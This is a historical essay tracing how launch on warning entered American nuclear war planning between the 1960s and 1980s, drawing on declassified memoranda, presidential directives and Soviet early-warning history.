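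The Planning Board's figures show why silos looked like a good investment. The Board estimated how many of the best Soviet missiles an attacker would need for a 90 per cent chance of producing a blast of more than 100 pounds per square inch at a single target: thirty-three in January 1960, eight by mid-1963, and four for a missile the Soviet Union might have between 1965 and 1970. Even at four for each silo, an attacker would have needed 4,000 missiles for the same chance against each of 1,000 separate silos. But the falling estimates also fit Wiesner's earlier warning to Eisenhower that hardening would protect less and less as Soviet missiles became more accurate.

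Still, the MIDAS ruling is weak evidence that McNamara opposed launch on warning, because he had other reasons to hold the satellites back. In late 1961 a group under Jack Ruina, head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, had reviewed the programme for him. According to NORAD (1962), the group concluded that MIDAS could probably detect liquid-fuelled rockets but might never detect solid-fuelled ones, and that its design was probably too complicated to be reliable enough to deploy. The group did not expect the system before 1966. The U.S. Space Force history also mentions photographs from the Corona spy satellites, which had shown that the Soviet missile threat was much smaller than expected.

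General Bernard Schriever, who led Air Force Systems Command and was responsible for developing MIDAS, protested a week after the ruling. In *DOD Program Change (4.4.040) on MIDAS (239A)*, a letter to the secretary of the Air Force, Schriever (1962) wrote that he was more concerned about what the guidance implied for defence philosophy than about the programme itself. He thought that treating warning as less and less important would limit national leaders' choices. He also objected that the guidance gave no credit to the deterrent value of "unequivocal warning", which he believed radar alone could not provide, or to the protection that extra time could give civilians.

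Schriever also answered critics who feared that sunlit clouds would hide missiles from an infrared sensor or be mistaken for them. He replied that the latest MIDAS flight had encountered no such interference, and that the heat from Atlas and Titan I missiles was at least ten times what the sensors had been designed to detect. Satellites could also identify where an attack came from, which would help leaders decide which country was responsible. Schriever did not propose in the letter that the United States fire its missiles based on a warning.

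The only evidence for that part of the dispute is a witness's recollection that Schriever once justified MIDAS to McNamara by saying it would make launch on warning possible. The witness said McNamara was "furious" and replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure that enough survived.

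The story comes from a later interview with Ruina, which the historian Jeffrey Richelson cited in his book on the warning satellites. Ruina was not a neutral observer, since he had led the group that found against MIDAS, and the National Security Archive places the exchange only "at some point during the Kennedy administration". Burr, the Archive's editor, knew of no document in which Schriever explicitly argued for launch on warning. The gist is still plausible because it agrees with McNamara's guidance on warning, and the Archive cites an article McNamara wrote in 1983 as a sign that he kept his objections long after leaving office. The exact words and the figure of 10,000 are less reliable.

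In 1961 McNamara told Senator Stennis that fifteen minutes was enough to launch the bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. The Archive suggests that he may have been ambivalent about launch on warning, but Stennis had asked what was possible, and McNamara's reply described a capability. He called the time needed for a decision "the governing factor", and his estimate that an order could reach commanders in under three minutes assumed no delay in deciding. In the same reply he referred to America's "second strike philosophy", meaning a strategy of retaliating after an attack.

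The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force's plans for them were hard to reconcile with waiting out an attack before launching. In 1964 their main targets were about 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other places that the Air Force wanted to destroy before the weapons there could be used. Planners call this counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Because some missiles would fail, planners assigned an average of 1.67 to each target, or almost exactly 1,000 in total. If a first strike had destroyed any of the missiles, the rest could not have covered every target at that rate.

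The National Security Archive concludes that ideas of pre-emption or launch on warning "necessarily underlay" this planning. McNamara was committed to a force that could wait, but the Air Force had assigned it targets that were best struck quickly. The war plan also kept its option to strike first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming. But in September 1963, after hearing that Soviet retaliation could kill or injure 30 million Americans, Kennedy said that pre-emption was "not possible for us".

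### Bombers that could turn back

Officials refused to fire missiles on warning, but they did plan to launch bombers on warning. In 1958 Eisenhower had approved a procedure called positive control. After an alarm, armed bombers would fly to assigned points in the Arctic, not far from Soviet territory, and wait for orders. A crew that received no order to attack had to return to base, so commanders could launch the bombers on what National Security Council planners called "equivocal warning".

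Positive control separated the decision to launch the bombers from the decision to start a nuclear war. Officers had to make the first within minutes, but launching on a false alarm would do little harm beyond wasting fuel and frightening people. The second decision could wait while the bombers were in the air. Fifteen minutes of warning could thus give leaders hours to find out what had happened, which is the clearest case in this period of a faster sensor making a slower decision possible. The rule that bombers turn back unless ordered to continue guarded against accidents, but it could also bring them home after a real attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications. Eisenhower had partly addressed this problem by giving top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president.

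Warning may also have reduced the risk of nuclear accidents by letting bombers wait on the ground. Under a practice called airborne alert, some bombers were always flying with nuclear weapons on board, which protected them from a surprise attack but risked an accident. A force that could count on fifteen minutes' notice had less need of this practice. McNamara told Stennis that the Air Force should begin an airborne alert if warning ever fell to an unacceptable level.

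Strategic Air Command ended routine airborne alert in 1968, and the timing suggests that the main cause was an accident rather than better warning. That January, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. The flights had continued for four years after BMEWS was completed, and the first successful DSP satellite was still three years away. McNamara's reply shows that officials regarded warning and airborne alert as partial substitutes, so good radar probably made the flights easier to give up, though the reply doesn't establish that warning was the Air Force's reason for ending them.

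### "Fire on warning"

By the late 1960s launch on warning was a familiar idea in the Pentagon, though it was not policy. In 1967, when the Air Force complained that the United States could not adequately deter a large attack, Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's senior aides, replied that Soviet leaders already had "a great deal to worry about", including American "launch-on-warning tactics". Enthoven was counting on Soviet leaders being unable to rule out such tactics, not proposing that the United States adopt them.

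Strategic Air Command went further the next year. Its planners worried that a pindown attack would trap the Minuteman missiles in their silos. They concluded that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but was "politically unacceptable", according to a command history that the National Security Archive has published in part. The Archive's editors suggest that the political difficulty was probably the loss of presidential control.

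The planners did not think that difficulty was permanent. They expected the objections to weaken as new warning systems arrived and as the procedures for consulting national leaders became more "streamlined". The missiles would also have to react faster, and the command would need to change its safety rules and crew checklists. This supports the absorption claim, because officers planned to use better sensors to launch faster and also planned to trim other safeguards. But a threat to the missiles first prompted their interest, as the rival account would predict.

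In 1969 launch on warning gained support from two opponents of Safeguard, the antimissile system that President Nixon had decided to build to protect American ICBMs. Senators William Fulbright and Albert Gore Sr. said that launching the ICBMs on warning would protect them better. Nixon wanted Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to answer the senators in conversations with newspaper columnists. Larry Lynn, a defence analyst on Kissinger's staff, wrote the brief. *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* (Lynn, 1969) called the doctrine "dangerous and irresponsible".

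| Warning system | False-report rate in Lynn's brief |
|---|---|
| Over-the-horizon system (440-L) | 50 per cent of initial reports; 10 per cent after ten more minutes of processing |
| BMEWS | 40 to 50 false reports a year |
| New satellite (later DSP) | Perhaps one false alarm a year |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the reports received and the others are yearly totals. Lynn also did not say how many of the BMEWS reports got past the staff who checked them. The 440-L system promised twenty-three to twenty-five minutes of warning, but waiting ten minutes for processing would reduce that to between thirteen and fifteen, no better than BMEWS. Even after that wait, one report in ten would still be false.

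The brief was written to support Safeguard, and Lynn himself doubted that many serious opponents of the system really wanted the president to adopt launch on warning. The false-report rates were top secret, so Kissinger could not give them to the columnists. He could tell them instead that geese or sunspots might trigger an attack on Russia or China.

Lynn also made an argument that did not depend on false alarms. Even with a foolproof warning system, he wrote, a president would first have to find out as fully as possible how many missiles were coming, where they had come from, where they would land and whether the attack was deliberate, and then choose a suitable response. Launching on warning would leave time for "only a spasm reaction". A satellite that gave one false alarm a year would largely answer the worry about geese. It could also show where missiles had been launched and roughly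 how many there were, but not whether the launch was deliberate.

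## How did launch on warning enter the American war plan?

In 1969 Lynn's brief for Kissinger called launch on warning dangerous and irresponsible. On 1 October 1979 it became an option in the SIOP. No president announced a change of policy in between, and Carter and Reagan both signed directives against relying on it. The capability changed first, and officials came to want it even when they opposed using it.

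### A capability without a doctrine

In the spring of 1970 Gerard Smith, who had doubted ten years earlier that NATO's missiles needed to react quickly, was leading the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. After a Soviet negotiator mentioned launching missiles from their silos on warning, Smith questioned the wisdom of firing when the only evidence was a "possibly fallible reading of signals" from sensors. According to the National Security Archive, he saw some advantage in leaving Moscow unsure what the United States would do, since the doubt might deter an attack and give him leverage in the talks, but he thought it riskier for Soviet leaders to misunderstand American policy. On 19 May he cited a remark on policy by Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, but it was a weak commitment, since Laird had only expressed the hope that no administration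 or Congress would ever adopt "that kind of strategy".

Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, told a State Department colleague over lunch that October that launch on warning had been "always contrary to US strategic policy" and would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. He feared that even under a SALT agreement the Soviet Union could fit its largest ICBM, the SS-9, with several independently aimed warheads and so threaten the American silos. As he described it, the United States might then come to depend on launch on warning without having chosen it as a policy.

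Harold Brown was more favourable. He had been President Johnson's secretary of the Air Force, and by 1970 he was president of the California Institute of Technology and a SALT delegate. In January 1971 the government's arms control advisers discussed whether the Soviet Union could destroy the Minuteman missiles and the bombers in a single surprise attack. Submarine missiles aimed at the bomber bases would have a shorter flight than ICBMs aimed at the silos, so they would hit first if the Soviet Union fired both at once. To make them land together, it would have to launch the ICBMs first, and Brown pointed out that this would risk an American launch on warning.

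At this meeting, Commander Martin said the president would have about twenty minutes to decide on such a launch. In its 2001 edition, the Archive took his matter-of-fact tone as a sign that American plans already included the option. That is a lot to infer from one remark, since Martin spoke of what a president "might decide", which requires a capability but not a prepared set of targets.

Eight days later Frank Perez, the State Department intelligence analyst, set out the argument for the capability in a paper for Leon Sloss, who worked on security policy in another part of the department. Perez wrote that he was "not advocating" its adoption. He reasoned that the capability would deter a Soviet attack because Soviet leaders would notice that the United States could get its Minuteman missiles "off the ground in time" and would expect intolerable damage in return.

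Perez also considered what to do if the Soviets attacked anyway. He advised against launching the whole force, because that would invite attacks on American cities, and suggested sending 200 to 300 Minutemen against important military targets away from Soviet population centres. The Archive doubts that an attack on this scale would have limited the war. It would also have left most of the American missiles exposed. The United States had 1,000 Minutemen, so a launch of 250 would leave 750 in their silos for Soviet warheads to destroy. A president could not save most of the missiles without giving up on limiting the war.

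In May 1971 Brown made a similar case in a letter to Kissinger. He thought the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make attacking the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition for Moscow, and that the United States could achieve that ability fairly easily in the mid-1970s. He conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", and he did not necessarily want a doctrine of using it.

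A simple calculation shows why a capability might deter even if nobody promised to use it. Suppose a Soviet attack would destroy a fraction *d* of 1,000 missiles left in their silos, and that Soviet planners put the chance that the president would launch the missiles first at *p*. The number they should expect to escape is:

expected number of missiles to escape = 1,000 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

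Suppose an attack would destroy nine-tenths of 1,000 missiles. If there is no chance of an early launch, 100 escape destruction. If Soviet planners see one chance in five of an early launch, the expected number rises to 280. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest doubt among Soviet planners could undermine the case for attacking.

Deterrence depends on the Soviet estimate of *p*, but the danger of accidental war depends on its true value. A president who is likely to launch on a real warning is also likely to launch on a false one that looks just as convincing. By distinguishing between a capability and a doctrine, Brown was in effect trying to keep the Soviet estimate high and the true value low.

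K. Wayne Smith, who directed program analysis for the National Security Council (NSC), was not fully persuaded. He warned Kissinger that in a crisis such a capability could encourage either side to act hastily. His objection also applies to the bluff, because Soviet leaders who believed that the United States would launch its missiles at the first alarm might rush their own decisions, even if the president had no intention of launching.

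### What the launch crews practised

Bruce Blair served in a Minuteman launch crew while officials in Washington were discussing launch on warning as a future capability. He recalled a hundred practice launches and a command system designed for launch on warning. His recollections are the main evidence that the missile force was preparing for it years before the war plan contained a formal option.

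Blair knew the crew drills firsthand, and other evidence fits his account. He served as the first DSP satellites were coming into use, and RAND's launch estimate supports his three-minute figure for the crews' work. Strategic Air Command's planners had concluded in 1968 that firing on warning would require new crew checklists. If Blair is right that the old eleven-minute procedure was gone by the time he served, somebody had changed the crews' instructions.

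But Blair gave these accounts in 2001 and 2019, decades after leaving the force, and by then he was the best-known critic of prompt launch. The drills are also ambiguous, because the crew's job was the same whether the president had ordered the launch on a satellite report, after an explosion or before the enemy had fired. Speed was useful in all three cases, and the SIOP still included a pre-emptive option. Blair may have known from his training which case the exercises assumed, but we can't tell from the drills alone.

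His testimony is therefore good evidence of what the launch crews could do and what they expected, but weaker evidence that the whole command system depended on launch on warning, because he could not observe most of that system from an underground launch center.

The Archive relies on Blair when it concludes that launch on warning was already part of American nuclear planning in the early 1970s, and it supposes that Brown did not know this when he wrote to Kissinger. But Brown had recently run the Air Force, and in 1971 he still thought the capability was a few years off. Both men may have been right, because Blair's service began in 1972, when the satellites were only starting to provide the warning Brown was waiting for.

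### Keeping Moscow guessing

By 1975 analysts could treat a fast launch as technically possible and ask what purpose it would serve. Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND report for the Air Force, thought fears of a disarming Soviet strike were exaggerated but saw no good way to make the Minuteman force survivable.

They called their version of the idea "launch under attack assessment." They argued that it would not be credible until the government decided how serious an attack must be before a president considered launching, and how confident the president must be in the information. The missiles also needed targets other than silos the Soviet Union had already emptied.

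According to the National Security Archive's summary of the report, Builder and colleagues recommended developing the technical capability to launch on warning "for their deterrence value", so that no adversary could assume the missiles would still be there when its warheads arrived. They advised against declaring launch on warning as policy, since they expected critics to oppose it "as both dangerous and unstable". They also did not want the country to depend on it. They thought saving the ICBMs was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

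President Ford's advisers reached a similar position at an NSC meeting on 22 December 1975. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, argued that Soviet leaders would find it very hard to contemplate an attack on the silos. The United States could reply with submarines and bombers, and could also launch its ICBMs on warning. He said the Minuteman force alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Six years earlier, his staff had prepared arguments for him against launch on warning.

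Fred Iklé, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous". Kissinger answered that the command system could be arranged so that no missile was launched without "presidential authority". This met only part of the objection, because a president could still authorize a launch in response to a false alarm.

Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders wanted to keep the Soviet Union uncertain about whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviets. Gerard Smith had considered the same kind of ambiguity in 1970 and judged it too risky. The minutes do not show Ford adopting a launch-on-warning policy.

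That fear required some belief in the American capability. The Air Force planned to strengthen that belief by launching a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a signal from a DSP satellite. In a memorandum that the Archive obtained from the Pentagon, Wallace Henderson generally supported the plan. He thought a demonstration would "add credibility" to official statements that the United States could launch on warning, and would ease worries about Minuteman's poor chances of surviving more accurate Soviet missiles. He also warned that it might "revive emotional responses in Congress".

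Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled the demonstration, perhaps because he thought it too controversial. It would have tested whether a satellite report could reach a launch crew quickly enough to be useful, but not the hardest step, because everyone involved would have known that the launch was coming and that no war had begun.

### The Pentagon studies of 1978

President Carter's administration reviewed American nuclear strategy and forces in 1977 and 1978, with Brown now secretary of defense. On 26 June 1978 Brown received a study of the ICBM force from Russell Murray, the assistant secretary in charge of program analysis, titled *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (Murray, 1978). One of the attached papers dealt with launch under attack.

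The government has released the study only with deletions, so the Archive writes that the analysts "apparently" found that the United States had an operational capability. This is weaker evidence than a published test result. If the analysts did find this, the United States had the capability by mid-1978, a few years after Brown had predicted.

The analysts first considered deterrence and agreed with Brown's earlier argument. A believable ability to launch under attack would create "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders about the result of a first strike. The analysts then asked whether launching under attack could keep the ICBM force effective if deterrence failed, and concluded that it was "not a viable alternative for modernizing the ICBM force".

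One reason was the shortage of time, and another was that the president might be dead or out of reach. Authority would then have to pass within minutes to a surviving successor who could communicate with the forces and already understood the situation. The Archive notes that this would raise constitutional questions. The president and every likely successor would need to know the attack-assessment systems thoroughly in advance, because nobody could explain them during an attack.

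Better communications and more training might have reduced these problems, but they could not have removed the analysts' objection to a force whose survival depended on a hurried decision. A president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon policy official, took the same view that autumn in a short paper, *Launch on Warning*. He thought it useful to remind the Soviet Union that the United States might launch on warning, and to take some steps to make this feasible. But he called adopting it "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective", and considered reliance on it unacceptable on military, technical, political and, in his own opinion, moral grounds. Censors have removed most of his reasoning. The surviving text is the clearest statement of the position that Brown and the RAND analysts had been developing,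 which was that the United States should keep the capability and let Moscow worry about it, but not depend on it.

The next study turned this position into a recommendation for the war plan. Its director was Leon Sloss, for whom Perez had written in 1971. Brown (1978) sent Carter the results with *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, dated 28 November. Sloss's team reported that there was no plan for launching only the ICBMs under attack. If a president launched them anyway, they would fly to their existing SIOP targets, causing heavy civilian casualties and probably retaliation against American cities. Planners had chosen those targets as part of a larger attack, so hitting them alone would serve no particular purpose.

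The team wanted an ICBM option "that is less escalatory than current plans". This wording helps to explain how Blair could have practised launch on warning before the option existed. A president in 1973 could presumably have ordered one of the existing attack options on the strength of a warning, but the war plan had no set of targets designed for launch on warning. The 1978 recommendation was therefore partly an attempt to give the president a less destructive option.

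Sloss's team acknowledged the disadvantages of launch under attack. In many situations, they wrote, it would "rule out a real choice by the President", who should not have to "use or lose" the missiles if there were other options. Relying on it would also increase the risk of accidental war. They still recommended a package, to be ready from 1981–82. Its targets would include Soviet military and command sites, defence factories, launch sites for anti-satellite weapons and bases for anti-submarine forces. The last two were included because the Soviet Union could use them to attack American satellites and submarines, which the United States would need in a long war.

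Brown told Carter that the Pentagon intended to move promptly on this option. He wrote that the land-based missiles would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and stay so for years, even if the government quickly began to redeploy them in a safer form. Draft instructions that Sloss circulated in December, in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978), called the option "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence". They told the Joint Chiefs to prepare several versions so that Brown could compare the damage each would do to its targets with the number of people it would kill. They also told them to keep the option out of the war plans until it fitted a new system of "building blocks", small groups of targets that a president could combine into larger attacks.

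### SIOP-5D and Odom's objections

On 25 April 1979 the Joint Chiefs briefed senior officials on the latest major revision of the SIOP. They also presented simulated Soviet attacks, which the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) describes. Analysts playing the Soviet side could not be sure of destroying the alert bombers or the links between national leaders and the submarines, but they might do very well against both if the American response to warning was "at all delayed or confused".

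According to another briefing, within minutes of starting an attack (the exact number is censored), the Soviet Union could expect to have destroyed every major part of the American command system except Strategic Air Command's airborne command post and a communications network designed to work after an attack. The losses would include the White House and the helicopter meant to evacuate the president. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was anxious for officials to see the importance of improving the helicopter and moving the president's command aircraft inland from Andrews Air Force Base.

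The summary does not mention any discussion of launch under attack. But the briefings are relevant to dependence on it, because they show that even a president who relied on bombers and submarines had reasons to act quickly. Those weapons could survive an attack on the silos, but orders still had to reach them. The officials discussed ways to repair the command system, and such repairs would have helped a president to wait.

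Five months later, on 1 October, a launch-under-attack option took effect in SIOP-5D, the newest version of the war plan. The evidence is a paper on targeting doctrine that two Strategic Air Command colonels, Kearl and Locke, wrote that December. According to the Archive's 2001 edition, the paper's release was the first official confirmation that the SIOP contained such an option. Because the option used only Minuteman missiles, planners classed it as a Selective Attack Option, smaller than the Major Attack Options at the centre of the SIOP.

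The option arrived at least fifteen months before Sloss's team had wanted its package ready, and it seems to have been a different package. A week after it took effect, William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, criticized it in a memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (1979). He wrote that it was aimed at "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets", and that planners had given little thought to why they chose those targets.

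| | Sloss's recommendation, 1978 | SIOP-5D, October 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | ICBMs only | Minuteman ICBMs only |
| Date | Ready from 1981–82 | In force from 1 October 1979 |
| Targets | Military, command and defence-production sites, plus anti-satellite and anti-submarine bases | Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, according to Odom |
| Civilian deaths | As few as the attack's purpose allowed | Unknown |

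Strategic Air Command may have put together a temporary option from existing target lists while the Joint Chiefs worked on a better one, or its planners may have preferred their usual targets. The released documents do not show which explanation is right. Odom opposed the option and may have described it too harshly, but he worked closely on nuclear targeting and was writing privately to his own superior, who could have checked what he said.

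Odom's first objection was that American tactical warning was "just not good enough" to show whether an attack was aimed at the missile fields. He worried even more about the high probability that the Soviet Union would attack and disable the warning systems. A sudden loss of sensors would be alarming, but a president could not tell from it where the missiles were going. Odom was writing a few weeks before the false alarm of November 1979, when, as the Archive points out, the warning satellites and other sensors helped to show that no attack was under way.

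The argument about empty silos is strong but incomplete. In the simulated attacks that the Joint Chiefs had presented in April, the Soviet side kept a large reserve of warheads, so some silos might still have held missiles. To hit those silos, the United States needed to know quickly which ones they were. Sloss's team had said that American forces needed to improve at learning the status of Soviet forces after an attack. Without that information, many Minutemen would have hit empty silos, as Odom feared.

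Odom also warned of fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads arriving nearby. If a president launched the Minuteman option and then ordered a Major Attack Option a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy large numbers of American warheads in the second wave. A president who launched the Minutemen to avoid losing them might therefore weaken a larger attack that followed, and would have had only minutes to consider this risk.

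Odom's last point was political. The administration said it wanted to control escalation, and he argued that news of the option would look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior. He asked Brzezinski to have Brown withdraw the option. The Archive doubts that the memorandum went further than Brzezinski, and the option stayed in the plan.

### Two presidential directives

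Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980, almost ten months after launch on warning had entered the SIOP as an option. The directive, published by the Office of the Historian as *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, keeps the policy of not relying on launching nuclear weapons on warning, but it also orders enough planning, especially for ICBMs vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, to "provide the President the option of so launching".

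The launch-under-attack option was in the war plan before Carter issued PD-59, but the military had developed it with his knowledge. Brown had told him in November 1978 that the Pentagon would develop such an option. The directive gave presidential authority to planning that was already well advanced.

Odom played a central part in drafting PD-59, despite his objections the previous autumn. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), edited by William Burr, reports that members of the NSC staff considered launch on warning "operationally a very dangerous thing". Burr describes PD-59 as a bureaucratic compromise. Odom wanted a flexible system that could find and strike new targets during a war, and saw little value in the SIOP's massive attacks. Strategic Air Command's leaders considered those attacks essential, so the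 directive provided for both.

The launch-on-warning passage never leaked, so few people outside the White House and the Pentagon could debate it. Newspapers disclosed much of PD-59 in August 1980, which is how the secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, learned of the directive. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, warned that the new strategy would create pressure for "firing on warning", unaware that the directive already provided for it.

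Reagan replaced PD-59 in October 1981 with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). It repeated the policy of not relying on launch on warning, but applied it only to launching forces "in an irrevocable manner". This left commanders free to send up bombers, as they had been prepared to do since the 1950s. The directive also required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". Ford's advisers had expressed this attitude in a private meeting, and NSDD-13 made it written presidential policy.

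The two presidents' policies probably differed less than they appear to. The Archive sees some contrast because NSDD-13 appears to forbid launching ICBMs on warning, though not to rule out the launch-under-attack option in the SIOP. But both presidents rejected relying on launch on warning, which a government can do while keeping the option available. The Joint Chiefs also defined launch on warning and launch under attack almost identically, so it would make little sense to forbid the first while planning for the second.

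It was unclear whether the forces could have followed the policy. A country that does not rely on early launch must be able to give orders after an attack, and the 1979 briefings had cast doubt on that ability. The Pentagon's 1981 report made clear that no one could count on an early launch either. According to the Archive, fixing this problem was an important motive for the Reagan administration's spending on command and communications. The same improvements could help a president launch sooner or wait longer.

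### From Minuteman to the whole triad

Before Brown left office with Carter in January 1981, Strategic Air Command persuaded him that the Minuteman force alone was not enough. In the 1980s the launch-on-warning option grew to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles, which made it a Major Attack Option covering all three parts of the American nuclear "triad".

This was almost the opposite of what Sloss's team had intended. They had wanted a smaller attack that would kill fewer civilians and give the Soviet Union less reason to strike American cities. The expanded version offered the president a much larger attack in response to the same few minutes of warning. The argument for launching on warning was now about carrying out the war plan fully and promptly, not just saving vulnerable missiles. That is closer to dependence on launch on warning than anything in the documents of the 1970s.

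The evidence for this last step is thinner than for the earlier ones. The Archive's account of the expansion cites Blair's 1993 book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, rather than a declassified war plan. It also cites him for the claim that American planners in the 1980s gave less importance to confirming nuclear explosions before a launch. Blair knew far more by then than he had as a launch officer, because he had studied the command system for years, including for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Still, much of the evidence for dependence on launch on warning, both before and after the option entered the SIOP, comes from him.

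The government has not released the option's target list. It is unclear whether SIOP-5D required confirmed nuclear explosions before a launch. The Joint Chiefs' dictionary definition suggests that it did not, because the definition allows launch before the first impact, but commanders' instructions may have differed. The date when planners first believed they had a working capability also remains classified, and Blair thought the capability had probably developed gradually. Many records of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command from the early 1970s were still closed when the Archive published its first collection in 2001. The Pentagon classified Blair's own study for the Office of Technology Assessment so highly that by 2019 the Archive had been unable to find a copy.

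## Did the Soviet Union adopt launch on warning?

By 1982 the Soviet Union had radars around its borders and satellites watching the American missile fields. Historians disagree about how Soviet leaders intended to use the warning. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved. Pavel Podvig, a Russian physicist who studies his country's nuclear forces, thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch. Much of the evidence comes from the memories of retired officials, who contradict one another.

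### Radars, satellites and their gaps

The Soviet warning system grew out of missile defence. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) describes how engineers adapted the first radars from a satellite-tracking design. They began building two in 1963–64, at Olenegorsk in the Russian Arctic and Skrunda in Latvia, and the military accepted both for service in August 1970. Judging by their coverage, Podvig thinks the radars were probably meant mainly to alert the antimissile system defending Moscow.

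The United States first used missile warning to help get its bombers off the ground. The Soviet Union had no equivalent use for it because, as Podvig notes, the country did not keep armed bombers on alert.

In 1972 designers drafted a plan for an integrated warning system. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect American missiles soon after launch, and ordinary radars on Soviet territory would pick up the warheads as they approached. Podvig describes this as the first Soviet plan for a system good enough to support launch on warning. Much of the system came late or not at all. The over-the-horizon radars never played a significant part. The main radar network went on duty in two stages, in October 1976 and January 1979. Two larger radars, at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan, followed in 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule.

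The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had a worse start. While American DSP satellites looked straight down at the Earth, the Oko satellites followed elongated orbits that took them out to about 39,700 kilometres. From there they looked across the edge of the Earth and could detect a rocket's flame against the cold background of space, which avoided the difficult task of distinguishing a flame from a sunlit cloud. But each satellite had the right view of the American missile fields for only about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore required at least four satellites, and the designers planned for nine so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind every satellite viewing the fields at once.

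The Soviet Union is unlikely to have had a policy of launching on satellite warning in the 1970s, because its satellites could not have reliably provided that warning. Of the first thirteen, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and eleven of thirty-one satellites had blown up this way by 1983, when engineers removed the charges. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when it never had more than two working satellites. Until 1981, the satellites could not see the operational American missile fields from their orbits and were most likely watching test launches from California. The number of working satellites reached seven in 1982, and the military formally accepted the system for service that December.

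The finished system still had large gaps. The Oko satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarine patrol areas, and the first satellite designed to watch the oceans did not fly until 1991. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, writes that the radar network of the late 1970s also did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west. He thinks the military could accept these gaps because it only needed to detect a massive attack. Such an attack would have to include land-based missiles, which at least some of the radars would detect, and enough Soviet missiles would survive a smaller attack to retaliate.

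### The time that geography left

The Soviet Union had no forward radar sites like those of BMEWS and had to keep its radars on its own territory. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, estimated that a radar on home soil gives about ten minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, while the forward American radars could give up to twenty.

Satellites could give either country about thirty minutes' warning. But a Soviet leader who wanted radar to confirm the warning had to wait until the warheads came into the radar's view. With satellites, the leadership learned sooner that something was wrong but had no more time after confirmation. Podvig therefore argues that the satellites did not give Soviet leaders more time to decide.

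Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet ICBMs, was more optimistic. His figures appear in one of the interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected for the Pentagon while working for the contractor BDM. Korobushin said that satellites detected an attack about thirty minutes before impact and that radars confirmed it about fourteen minutes before. An order then took thirteen seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed sixty seconds to get ready. On those figures:

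14 minutes − 13 seconds − 60 seconds ≈ 12.8 minutes

If a Soviet missile took as long as a Minuteman to get clear of its base, about two and a half minutes, Soviet leaders would have had a little over ten minutes to decide. This fits Korobushin's remark that the system could still launch in time if leaders took more than ten minutes. With Podvig's estimate of ten minutes of radar warning, they would have had about six minutes to decide.

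Geography therefore made launch on warning difficult but not impossible against an ICBM attack. Attacks from closer range left less time. A submarine-launched missile could reach Moscow in seventeen to twenty-two minutes, and the satellites could not detect its launch. General Andrian Danilevich, who had written doctrine for the Soviet General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that the American Pershing II missiles deployed in Europe in the 1980s could hit vital regions in six minutes. Podvig's point about geography is strongest for an attack that began with an attempt to kill the leadership.

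### The "small civil war" and the deep second strike

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union could not have launched on warning even with perfect sensors. Danilevich said that crews had to fuel the first missiles just before launch, which took five to six hours, and that attaching the stored warheads took another two or three. According to Podvig, Soviet planners in that decade gave little thought to how they would use their strategic forces. They expected to have time in a crisis to raise the missiles' readiness, and assumed that enough launchers would either survive an attack or fire first.

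In the second half of the 1960s, rival Soviet design bureaus proposed different missiles for the next generation and different ways of using them. The dispute, which participants called the "small civil war", forced officials to think harder about strategy. The government set up a high-level commission to settle it, and the commission recommended what Podvig calls a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation after riding out an attack. Under this plan, the government would put its ICBMs in hardened silos and develop missiles with several independently aimed warheads, so that each surviving missile could hit several targets. Podvig writes that officials also considered launch on warning at this time and rejected it.

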